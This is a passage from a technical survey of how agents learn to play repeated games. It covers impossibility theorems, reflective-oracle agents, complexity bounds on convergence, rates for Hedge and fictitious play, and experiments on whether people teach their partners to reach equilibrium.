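Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that in many games they can't. In his example, two people play matching pennies, and each gives some probability to only three strategies for the other: tossing a fair coin every round, always showing heads, and always showing tails.

Suppose the row player, who wants to match, sees ten heads in a row. It should now show heads, and after ten tails it should show tails. None of the three strategies adapts like this, so none is a best response. One best response is to make some first move and then always copy the column player's first move. The column player can likewise always show the opposite of the row player's first move. If both do this, and the row player starts with heads and the column player with tails, both show tails in every later round and the column player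 loses each time. It has seen the row player show both heads and tails, which rules out the two constant strategies, so it is now certain that the row player is tossing a coin. Every action does equally well against a coin, so the column player sees no reason to change its strategy.

Adding the copying strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best response would then have to exploit those as well and would again fall outside the set. Nachbar showed that this problem is general for "neutral" sets of strategies. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes simple variants of its members. It must also contain a deterministic version of any randomising strategy in it. One example is the set of strategies that a program of limited size can carry out.

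In matching pennies, suppose $s$ is any deterministic strategy in the row player's set. By neutrality, the column player's set contains the strategy $s'$ that always shows the opposite of what $s$ would show, so $s$ loses to $s'$ in every round. A row player that could learn to predict $s'$ would do better than this, since even tossing a coin breaks even on average. So $s$ is a best response only for a row player whose beliefs all but exclude $s'$. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes over is one too.

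Neutral sets therefore can't both be learnable and contain the players' best responses. This holds at any level of patience in matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and battle of the sexes. It also holds for sufficiently impatient players in all games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a broader diversity condition.

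The theorem shows only that cautious beliefs don't guarantee convergence, so Bayesian players may still converge. It also requires players to be able to learn every combination of strategies in the set, including ones that no sensible player would choose. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) points out that convergence requires only optimal play to be learnable. It shows that players can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

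### Opponents with private payoffs

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. In its version of matching pennies, the players win snacks instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose the row player values a win on heads at $1+\omega$, and its other payoffs are still 1 and −1. If it thinks only about the current round, it is willing to randomise only if it expects heads from the column player with probability exactly

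$$\beta = \frac{2}{4+\omega} .$$

There are countably many possible histories, so the row player can make only countably many different forecasts. If nature draws $\omega$ from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts equals $2/(4+\omega)$ is zero. The row player therefore shows heads or tails for certain in every round, and so does the column player. If both could predict this, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

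The conclusion is the same for players who care about the future, but the proof is harder because they can be indifferent for more complicated reasons. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, with small independent random changes to the payoffs. For almost all such changes, with probability 1, some player's forecasts never become accurate even on average over time, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any rule for learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not.

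An outsider might still see frequencies close to equilibrium, as with fictitious play. The result also depends on players optimising exactly, so that they respond to even the smallest difference in payoffs. Foster and Young's later regret testing avoids the problem partly because its players ignore small losses.

### A class of agents that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that set. The set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out lacks this property, because a program that best responds to another by simulating it will never finish if the other is simulating it in turn.

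Their solution gives every program access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, even if those programs use the oracle themselves. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda(0\mid x)$ are the probabilities that $T$, running with the oracle, outputs 1 and 0, then the oracle $O$ must satisfy

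$$\lambda(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0 .$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random. Both conditions fail when the probability is exactly $p$, and both can also fail when the program sometimes runs forever without an output.

The oracle can avoid a paradox by randomising its answers. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which violates neither condition. A fixed-point argument shows that an oracle can be consistent for all programs at once.

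The set of strategies that programs can carry out with this oracle contains its own best responses, for three reasons:

1. Any program defines a proper strategy, because repeated queries with different values of $p$ home in on a probability for each action, even if the program sometimes fails to stop.
2. A program can list all the other programs and average their predictions with suitable weights. This average is a prior that gives every strategy in the set a positive probability.
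3. A program can find a best response to that prior. Suppose actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have long-run values $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$ between 0 and 1. The program queries whether a second program, which outputs 1 with probability $(V_\alpha - V_\beta + 1)/2$, does so more than half the time. If the answer is 1 it plays $\alpha$, and otherwise $\beta$.

The third step always picks the better action. An ordinary program could fail at this step because it can only approximate the two values and might never determine whether they are equal. If they are equal, the oracle may answer randomly, and either action is optimal. Agents that always best respond can therefore randomise in matching pennies.

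*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires every random strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart there, and some strategies in this set have none. One of them uses the oracle in round $t$ to contradict the $t$-th program on a list of all programs, so every deterministic strategy in the set disagrees with it at some point. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can be any real number, but here they must be computable. The oracle also influences the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

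Wyeth and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to known repeated games, a result they found the 2016 paper had stated but not correctly formulated or proved. If all players best respond to a prior of this kind, play eventually resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and in matching pennies impatient players come to randomise about evenly. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, a condition the 2016 paper had treated as necessary.

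### When the agents don't know the game

Best responding to such a prior isn't enough if the agents must also learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The row player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the column player always shows heads, so the row player wins two thirds of the time. Either could do better, but each has a prior that gives a very high probability to earning nothing forever if it changes its behaviour. Since it is earning something now, it never takes the risk or discovers its mistake. Its prior contains a grain of truth, but this makes its predictions accurate only for the actions it takes. A player who knew the game would know that tossing a coin wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

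Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, makes agents explore enough to avoid this trap. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current beliefs. A hypothesis covers both the game and the other agents.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the remaining future carries only a small share $\varepsilon_t$ of the discounted weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this takes 22 rounds for a share of 10% and 44 for 1%.
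3. It updates its beliefs on what it saw and draws again, with a smaller $\varepsilon_t$.

An agent with a pessimistic belief that uses Thompson sampling will occasionally draw a different hypothesis and act on it long enough to see the consequences. Leike and colleagues proved that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the oracle-based class, then in any computable shared environment, and for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each agent's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. The environment doesn't need to be a repeated game or a Markov game with finitely many states, and the agents don't need to know that other agents exist.

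This result is much more general than the guarantees for potential or zero-sum games, but it is weak in other ways. The probability tends to 1, but there is no bound on how long this takes. Agents may still respond badly in situations that never come up. The theorem also compares an agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has permanently harmed itself while exploring can still count as playing a best response.

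### What no program can compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so nobody can build these agents exactly. Leike and colleagues showed only that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answers. Their program fills in a table of approximate answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check for contradictions, and backtracks if it can't extend the table. The early answers settle eventually, but the program can't detect when they have, so anyone who stops it can't know how far off its answers are.

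Wyeth and colleagues extend this to games in which agents have more than two actions or different sets of actions. The Thompson sampling agents are still limit-computable, but the same limitation applies.

Even with faster computers, all the agents would also have to use the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and they differ in how they answer the queries that the definition leaves open. Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming a shared oracle, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Sharing an oracle is a form of coordination, as one would expect from Hart and Mas-Colell's "Coordination Conservation Law", so agents who share one are less independent than they seem.

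### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents discussed so far treat their own next action as a free choice that carries no information about what other agents will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. If two agents are copies of the same AI model, for instance, each agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do.

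An agent's belief that the other agent's choice is correlated with its own can change which action looks best. Suppose an agent in a one-off prisoner's dilemma believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is $3q$ if it cooperates and $q + 5(1-q)$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7. In a Nash equilibrium both agents defect, because each takes the other's choice as given.

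Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth, with a prior that favours simple universes and therefore universes with similar agents, which are shorter to describe. They prove that the agents' behaviour converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent best responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. These beliefs can be wrong, because an agent that always cooperates never sees how the other would have responded to defection, so it could go on overestimating how alike they are.

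Whether such an agent is rational depends on an old dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by the outcome they would expect on learning it had been chosen, so they endorse cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't affect what the copy does, so the agent always does better by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. If they are right, agents that predict each other well may settle on behaviour that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

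## How long convergence takes

The convergence results for Bayesian agents put no limit on how long the agents take to settle. Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule, in which players act at random until they repeat an equilibrium, is simple enough to time. Suppose $n$ players have $m$ actions each, and the game has one equilibrium in fixed actions. While everyone acts at random, they hit it in any round with probability $p = m^{-n}$, and they need two hits in a row. If $E$ is the expected wait from a fresh start and $E_1$ the expected wait just after a hit,

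$$E = 1 + pE_1 + (1-p)E, \qquad E_1 = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{1+p}{p^2}.$$

Convergence takes an average of 90 rounds for two players with three actions each, about 1.05 million rounds for ten players with two actions each, and about 1.1 trillion for twenty players with two actions each.

These figures assume that everyone keeps randomising until they succeed. Under the actual rule, when the players repeat a combination that isn't an equilibrium, anyone already playing a best response keeps that action while the others randomise, so the exact wait depends on the game. In the three-action game whose only equilibrium in fixed actions is (C, C), this raises the expected wait from 90 rounds to about 103. If each of two players instead has one action that is always strictly best, the wait falls to about 80.

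Convergence can be slow for three reasons. The problem may be so hard that every method is slow on some games. The learning rule may be slow on a game that another rule would handle quickly. Or the agents may use cautious settings, such as small steps or rare experiments. Better rules and settings can't remove the delay if the problem itself is hard. Teaching can also change the speed of convergence.

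### Problems that are hard for every method

Finding a Nash equilibrium, even in a two-player game, is as hard as finding the end of a very long path. Imagine $2^{100}$ rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit, and a short program that gives the next and previous room for any room you name. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. The path must end, because there are finitely many rooms and no room has a second entrance through which the path could loop back. But nobody knows a method that finds an end quickly for every such program. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to this one.

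An approximate equilibrium is somewhat easier to find. For two players with $N$ actions each and a fixed $\varepsilon$, one method takes roughly $N^{\log N}$ steps, which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. With a thousand actions and logarithms to base 2, that is still about $10^{30}$ steps.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain on why this matters for learning: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." The argument depends on the unproved assumption that no fast algorithm solves every problem in PPAD. It also concerns only computation, and independent learners have the further problem that none of them knows the whole game.

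In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour (2010) proved a limit that needs no such assumption. Their players can compute anything instantly, but each initially knows only its own payoffs and learns about the others from their moves. With two actions, a move conveys one bit, so $n$ players exchange $n$ bits per round. A task that requires $b$ bits therefore takes at least $b/n$ rounds.

The conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007), contains the proof for equilibria in fixed actions, which starts from a known problem. Two people each hold a list of strings of $n$ bits and want to know whether any string is on both lists. In the worst case they must exchange at least $2^n$ bits. Hart and Mansour turned this into a game by splitting the players into two teams and giving each team one of the lists. Each joint action is a string of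 $n$ bits. If it is on a team's list, every member of that team earns 2. Otherwise two members play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, so one of them always wants to change. A joint action is therefore an equilibrium only if it is on both lists, so finding an equilibrium, or establishing that there isn't one, solves the original problem. With 30 players this takes at least $2^{30}/30$ rounds, or about 36 million.

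The players could do much better than random search by agreeing in advance on an order for the joint actions and checking one per round, with each player signalling whether its own action would be a best response. Ten players would then finish within 1,024 rounds, compared with about 1.05 million for the two-round rule. In the worst case, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with the number of players, but most of the two-round rule's delay in this example is avoidable.

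Hart and Mansour also show that the expected number of bits is exponential when payoffs are random, with a coin toss deciding which action is better for each player against each combination of the others' actions. Much of the difficulty there is in establishing that a game has no equilibrium in fixed actions. But they also obtain a lower bound of order $2^{n/2}$ bits for games with four actions per player in which every series of improving moves must end, so an equilibrium always exists. Potential games are only some of the games with this property, so the bound doesn't directly show that convergence is slow in potential games.

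In an $n$-player extension of Jordan's game, one player's probability in the exact mixed equilibrium depends on $2^{n-2}$ separate facts about another player's payoffs. Writing down that probability exactly takes a very long number, so the result left open whether players could get close to equilibrium quickly. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed $\varepsilon$, $n$ uncoupled players with two actions each need a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, even if a small fraction of them may act arbitrarily. For two players with $N$ actions each, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as a small power of $N$. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) points out that the number of bits players must exchange to find an equilibrium determines, up to a logarithmic factor, how many rounds the fastest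 uncoupled rule needs.

Checking a proposed approximate equilibrium takes little communication by comparison, because each player only has to report whether it could gain by deviating. The size of the game does not explain the slow convergence either. Hart and Mansour show that $n$ players with two actions each can reach a correlated equilibrium after exchanging a number of bits that grows only polynomially with $n$, even though the game's payoff table has $2^n$ entries.

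### When actions also change the state

In ordinary games, agents can easily achieve low regret, which leads their average play to a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) showed that low regret is harder to achieve in Markov games, where actions affect future states. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method gives every agent low regret in all three-player Markov games, even if its designer knows the game and controls all the agents. The same holds for two-player games if the agents' policies may depend only on the current state and step.

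Roughly, the proof has players repeat a hard ordinary game over the steps of an episode. Suppose they used $T$ joint policies during learning, and someone draws one at random for a new episode. An agent that can react to the moves it sees can soon predict the others almost as well as if it knew which policy had been drawn, as a Bayesian player does when its prior contains the truth. It can then play a best response. If every agent has low regret, switching to this best response must gain it very little, so at some point the agents must have been playing an approximate Nash equilibrium of the hard game. An efficient way to achieve low regret would therefore be an efficient way to find Nash equilibria.

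Foster and colleagues show, without any assumption about PPAD, that when agents must learn an unknown game from experience, any method needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. Some methods avoid these limits by weakening the goal. For example, agents that share random bits can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, but their play while learning needn't have low regret.

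Yorulmaz and colleagues give an algorithm that lets independent agents achieve low regret in general Markov games, though slowly. With episodes of $H$ steps, the average error after $T$ episodes is at most a constant times $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium.

| Steps per episode | Error bound shrinks as | Episodes needed to halve it | Episodes needed to cut it tenfold |
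|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-3/4}$ | 2.5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 5 | $T^{-3/16}$ | 40 times as many | 215,000 times as many |
| 10 | $T^{-3/31}$ | 1,290 times as many | 22 billion times as many |

The constant in the bound also matters. With two agents, two actions and five steps, costs per episode lie between 0 and 5, so no agent can gain more than 5. Even with the best base step size, the bound doesn't fall below 5 until about $4\times10^{15}$ episodes. This is only an upper bound, so the agents might learn much faster.

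These figures also apply only when each agent learns, after every episode, exactly how well each of its actions would have done in every state. If an agent must estimate this from its own experience, convergence takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ times as many episodes. With five steps, halving the error then multiplies the number of episodes by around 320 instead of 40.

In games without a fixed end, discounting lets the agents ignore distant steps, which hardly matter. The number of steps they must consider grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the bound on episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. This bound can still be enormous. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm plans 51 steps ahead, and the exponent in the bound is also about 51.

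Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a nearly matching hardness result. If the path problem behind PPAD takes exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than the usual one, then for every fixed discount factor, independent agents cannot reach coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time to the accuracy the theorem considers. Their quasi-polynomial running time therefore probably can't be reduced to polynomial, although the result doesn't show that the exponent has to be as large as theirs.

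### Rules that are slower than they need to be

The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is an average regret of order $T^{-1/2}$ against any opponents. Optimistic versions can do better when all the agents use the same gradual rule, because payoffs then change little from one round to the next (*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, 2026).

In 2021 Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved that each agent's total regret under optimistic Hedge grows only as $\log^4 T$. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) improves this to $\log T$, so average regret per round falls as $(\log T)/T$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average of 0.001 takes about 9,100 rounds at this rate, compared with a million at the standard rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

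The standard rate is the best that ordinary Hedge can guarantee. According to *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025), Chen and Peng showed in 2020 that whatever learning rate two players use, ordinary Hedge leaves at least one of them with regret of order $\sqrt T$ in some game. The same paper describes a proof that uncoupled rules can't in general beat a rate of $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum games, so optimistic Hedge is close to the best possible there. These rates apply to averages over time. For current strategies, a class of methods that includes extra-gradient can do no better than $1/\sqrt T$, at least when the strategies aren't confined to probabilities.

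Fictitious play can be much slower. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game, but the bound that follows from her proof is only $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), by Daskalakis and Pan, gave a game with $n$ actions per player where the rate can be $t^{-1/n}$ if ties between equally good actions are broken in the way that slows convergence most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, showed that a fixed tie-breaking rule restores Karlin's rate in a class of games that includes this one.

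But the conjecture is false even without ties after the first move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-action game of this kind in which the rate is $t^{-1/3}$. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, both players cycle through the three actions in steadily longer runs. After $t$ rounds, the best action's total payoff against past play is of order $t^{1/2}$, so the average gain from switching to it is of order $t^{-1/2}$. Wang linked three copies of the game so that play moves from one copy to the next, and each visit undoes progress made in the others. A visit lasts about $t^{2/3}$ rounds and adds about $t^{1/3}$ to the total. There are about $t^{1/3}$ visits, so the total reaches $t^{2/3}$ and the average gain falls only as $t^{-1/3}$.

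Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended the idea with a computer-checked proof in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number $k\ge2$, they construct a zero-sum game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions in which the rate is $t^{-1/k}$, so no single exponent works for all zero-sum games. In the 20-action game, the rate is $t^{-1/4}$, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at Karlin's conjectured rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Such slow convergence may be rare in practice, because these games are carefully built and simulations had long seemed to support the conjecture.

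Fictitious play can also be slow when the players have identical interests. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, study a family of games that includes this one, where both players receive the number shown:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
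| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose they start at (D, A), where each earns 1. If they took turns best responding to each other's latest move, their payoffs would rise by 1 with each move, and they would reach the equilibrium, where each earns 7, in six moves. Under fictitious play they follow the same path but take between about 550 and 1,030 rounds to first play the equilibrium, depending on how they break ties. A player switches only when the new action would have earned as much over all past rounds as the current one. The new action gains just 1 per round on the current one, and catching up takes longer at every step. With six actions instead of four, reaching the equilibrium takes between 2.6 and 4.7 million rounds.

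Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to converge grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, no matter how the players break ties. Yet the problem is trivial because the players receive identical payoffs, so each could find the largest payoff in its own table and play its action from the pair that produces it.

### Cautious settings

Even with a good rule, agents may learn slowly because they take small steps. For the optimistic gradient rule in matching pennies, the formula for the rate of contraction implies that the distance from equilibrium falls tenfold in about 21 steps with a step size of 0.1, 108 with 0.05 and 2,900 with 0.01. For small steps, halving the step size makes convergence about four times slower. But if the step size is above about 0.144, the agents spiral outward and never settle.

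In the algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues, agents must update their earlier decisions in an episode more slowly, using a smaller step size, because these decisions determine which states come later. If early behaviour changed quickly, the conditions for later decisions would keep changing too. With five steps per episode and a million episodes, the step size for the first decision is about 30,000 times smaller than for the last.

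Exploration also delays convergence. An agent that learns only from its own experience must keep trying actions that look bad to find out whether they have become good. But trying bad actions lowers its reward, and doing so often keeps its play away from equilibrium. For an error of 0.1 with five steps and two actions, Yorulmaz and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.00025 per action. An agent that has otherwise given up an action then tries it about once in every 4,000 visits to a state. The agents also hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes while they collect enough of these trials, so more accurate estimates require a longer wait before any agent changes its policy.

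Settings that guarantee convergence are often far more conservative than a particular game requires. In experiments by Leonardos and colleagues, for example, agents converged in every run with steps thousands of times larger than the theory allows. Designers can speed up learning by using larger steps that work in tests, but they then rely on those tests rather than the theorem for evidence of convergence.

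## Teaching and speed in experiments with people

Fictitious play can take hundreds of rounds to reach an equilibrium that both players want. A player can save time by teaching, or playing its part of the equilibrium from the start and accepting lower payoffs until the other player follows. Economists have looked for teaching in experiments where people play the same game many times.

Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed an influential model in 2002 with two types of player, adaptive and sophisticated. Adaptive players respond only to past payoffs and moves. Sophisticated players estimate, possibly wrongly, how many players are adaptive, forecast how those players will respond, and allow for the effect of their own current action on later behaviour. The model's main use was in a trust game where one player meets a series of partners and can earn the trust of later ones by behaving well early on.

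### Two games, 64 students

In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) tested whether teaching helps people reach equilibrium. They had 64 New York University undergraduates play a game with three actions per player for 20 rounds in fixed pairs, then change partners and play a second game for another 20. One game was dominance-solvable and the other wasn't. Each game had a single equilibrium in fixed actions, and no other outcome was better for both players, so it was fairly obvious what to teach.

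In each round the players chose an action and stated how likely they thought each of their partner's actions was, and they earned more if their forecasts were accurate. The researchers could therefore check whether an action was a best response to the player's own beliefs. If it wasn't, the player was either making a mistake or giving up money for some later purpose.

Under their strict definition, a player's actions converge in round $t$ if the player chooses the equilibrium action in every round from $t$ to the end, and $t$ is no later than 18. A player's beliefs converge once the equilibrium action is a best response to them in every remaining round. A pair converges when the slower player's actions do. The researchers made an exception for three cases in which a player deviated only in the last round.

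By this definition, 17 of 32 pairs converged in the dominance-solvable game and 16 of 32 in the other. The table shows the average round in which the players in these pairs settled. When both players settled in the same round, both count as first.

| | Actions settled | Beliefs settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominance-solvable game, first to settle** | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| **Dominance-solvable game, second to settle** | 7.7 | 8.4 |
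| **Other game, first to settle** | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| **Other game, second to settle** | 8.7 | 8.6 |

The players who settled first chose the equilibrium action for an average of more than three rounds before they expected it to earn them the most. A player using fictitious play would never do this, because its beliefs have to change before its actions do. The players who settled second changed their actions and beliefs at about the same time, as a follower would.

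This comparison may exaggerate the difference. The researchers classified players by when their actions settled, then used the same number to calculate the gap between actions and beliefs. Someone who happened to settle early would show a gap even without meaning to teach. The difference became stronger when the researchers left out players who settled in the first round, but leaving them out doesn't completely remove the bias.

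Another clue is that when players acted against their own beliefs in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in the dominance-solvable game and 46% in the other. Hyndman and colleagues compare these figures with one third, the rate they would expect by chance. But a player who doesn't choose the best response has only two other actions, so random mistakes could produce a rate of up to one half, which is higher than the 46%.

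Repeated actions are better evidence of teaching. Players who never converged chose the equilibrium action for four or more rounds in a row 12 times, and only 3 of those runs began as best responses to the player's beliefs, compared with 36 of 50 such runs of other actions. Players who repeated the equilibrium action therefore usually didn't expect it to give them the highest immediate payoff when they started.

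### One pair that settled and one that didn't

In one pair that converged in the game that isn't dominance-solvable, the column player was the teacher. This player chose the equilibrium action in rounds 1 to 5, although another action was a better response to their stated beliefs. By round 4 the row player's beliefs had changed enough to make the equilibrium action a best response, but the row player didn't choose it until round 6. In that round the column player gave up and switched to another action.

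The column player went back to teaching in round 7. By then the row player had seen the lapse, and the equilibrium action was no longer a best response to the row player's beliefs. Those beliefs recovered in round 8, and both players chose the equilibrium from round 9 until the end.

In one pair that failed to converge in the dominance-solvable game, the row player chose the equilibrium action ten times in a row, although it was a best response to their beliefs in only two of those rounds. The column player also chose their equilibrium action in rounds 4, 7 and 8, but switched away each time. After round 10, the row player mostly stopped choosing the equilibrium action. The column player would have earned 37% more over the whole game by staying with their equilibrium action from round 4.

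Hyndman and colleagues blame the column player's beliefs, which never changed enough to make the equilibrium action a best response. These beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because the column player chose a best response to them in only 4 of the 20 rounds. The column player also chose the equilibrium action more often after the row player gave up, in 6 of the last 10 rounds compared with 3 of the first 10.

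Failed teaching was fairly common. Among players who didn't converge, the researchers found 22 runs in which a player chose the equilibrium action for at least three rounds in a row. In 16 of them, the player began by acting against their own beliefs. The average run lasted 5.64 rounds. In pairs that converged, when one player settled on the equilibrium action first, the other followed after an average of only 3.15 rounds. The researchers conclude that many failed teachers were patient enough but had slow partners.

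These averages differ partly because of how they are measured. They exclude failed runs of one or two rounds but include gaps that short. The gap also leaves out any teaching before a lapse. In the pair that converged, for example, the column player taught in seven of the first eight rounds, but the gap was only two rounds.

### How quickly followers change their beliefs

To measure how quickly players learned, Hyndman and colleagues used a formula from Cheung and Friedman in which older observations count for less. If $a_t$ is the partner's action in round $t$, the player's belief that the partner will choose action $k$ next is

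$$b_{t+1}(k) = \frac{\sum_{u=0}^{t-1}\gamma^u\,\mathbf{1}[a_{t-u}=k]}{\sum_{u=0}^{t-1}\gamma^u},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At $\gamma=1$ every past round counts equally, as in fictitious play. At $\gamma=0$ the player expects the partner to repeat the last action.

Suppose a teacher chooses some other action for five rounds and then the equilibrium action for three. With $\gamma=1$, the follower's belief that the teacher will choose the equilibrium action again is $3/8$, or 0.375. With $\gamma=0.5$, it is

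$$\frac{1+0.5+0.25}{1+0.5+\dots+0.5^7} \approx 0.88 .$$

For each player, the researchers found the $\gamma$ that best matched the beliefs the player stated over the 20 rounds. In the dominance-solvable game, $\gamma$ averaged 0.56 for followers and 0.85 for players who didn't converge. In the other game, the averages were 0.62 and 0.85.

These differences can greatly change how long a teacher must persist. Suppose a follower has seen five rounds of another action and will switch only when at least 80% sure of seeing the equilibrium action next. Reaching that point takes three rounds of teaching if $\gamma=0.56$ and eight if $\gamma=0.85$. Most of the failed teaching runs ended after three or four rounds.

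Convergence might itself lower the estimate of $\gamma$, because someone whose partner has settled soon becomes almost certain of what the partner will do, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also estimated $\gamma$ for each group as a whole, and leaving out all rounds more than two after convergence made the followers' estimates lower, not higher.

Players who didn't converge were no worse at responding to their beliefs than players who did. They chose best responses in 52% of rounds in the dominance-solvable game and 60% in the other, compared with 45% and 48% for players who converged, counting rounds only up to the one in which they settled. But the lower figures include teachers, who deliberately act against their beliefs. When the researchers compared followers alone with the players who didn't converge, again leaving out rounds after settling, they found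 no significant difference in how strongly expected payoffs affected choices.

### Making teaching harder

Hiding a partner's payoffs doesn't affect an uncoupled learner, but it makes teaching much harder because a teacher would not know which outcome to teach. Hyndman and colleagues tested this with 72 students who saw only their own payoffs. They also had 40 students play with a randomly chosen partner each round, which gave players little reason to give up earnings on teaching that would mostly benefit others. After the usual 20 rounds, both groups played 40 more that they had not been told to expect.

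The table shows how often players chose the equilibrium action.

| | Dominance-solvable, rounds 11–20 | Dominance-solvable, rounds 51–60 | Other game, rounds 11–20 | Other game, rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed partner, all payoffs visible** | 64.5% | not run | 55.3% | not run |
| **Fixed partner, own payoffs only** | 32.9% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| **New partner each round** | 36.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

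Hiding the partner's payoffs greatly reduced equilibrium play, so the participants weren't uncoupled learners. The result doesn't prove that teaching explains the difference, because a player can also use a partner's payoffs to predict what the partner will do.

The 93% figure shows that people can reach equilibrium without much teaching if the game is dominance-solvable. Row players almost never chose their dominated action. Column players then gradually dropped an action that made sense only against it, and by about round 40 the row players had dropped another of their own actions. Hyndman and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to this process, but say some teaching may have occurred too.

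Equilibrium play didn't pass 80% until rounds 41–50, whereas in the fixed pairs that converged, both players had settled by round 8 on average. Teaching seems to have helped some pairs settle much sooner, but nearly half of the fixed pairs still hadn't converged when the experiment ended at round 20.

Giving each player a fourth action made less difference. In each game 4 of 10 pairs converged, which isn't significantly different from the original results. Another 40 students played the original games without stating their beliefs. In the dominance-solvable game 65% of pairs converged, compared with 25% in the other game. That 25% is half the original rate. The difference could be due to chance ($p=0.074$), but asking people for their beliefs may have made them think more strategically. The researchers call for replication and for tests in a wider range of games.

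### Teachers who want different outcomes

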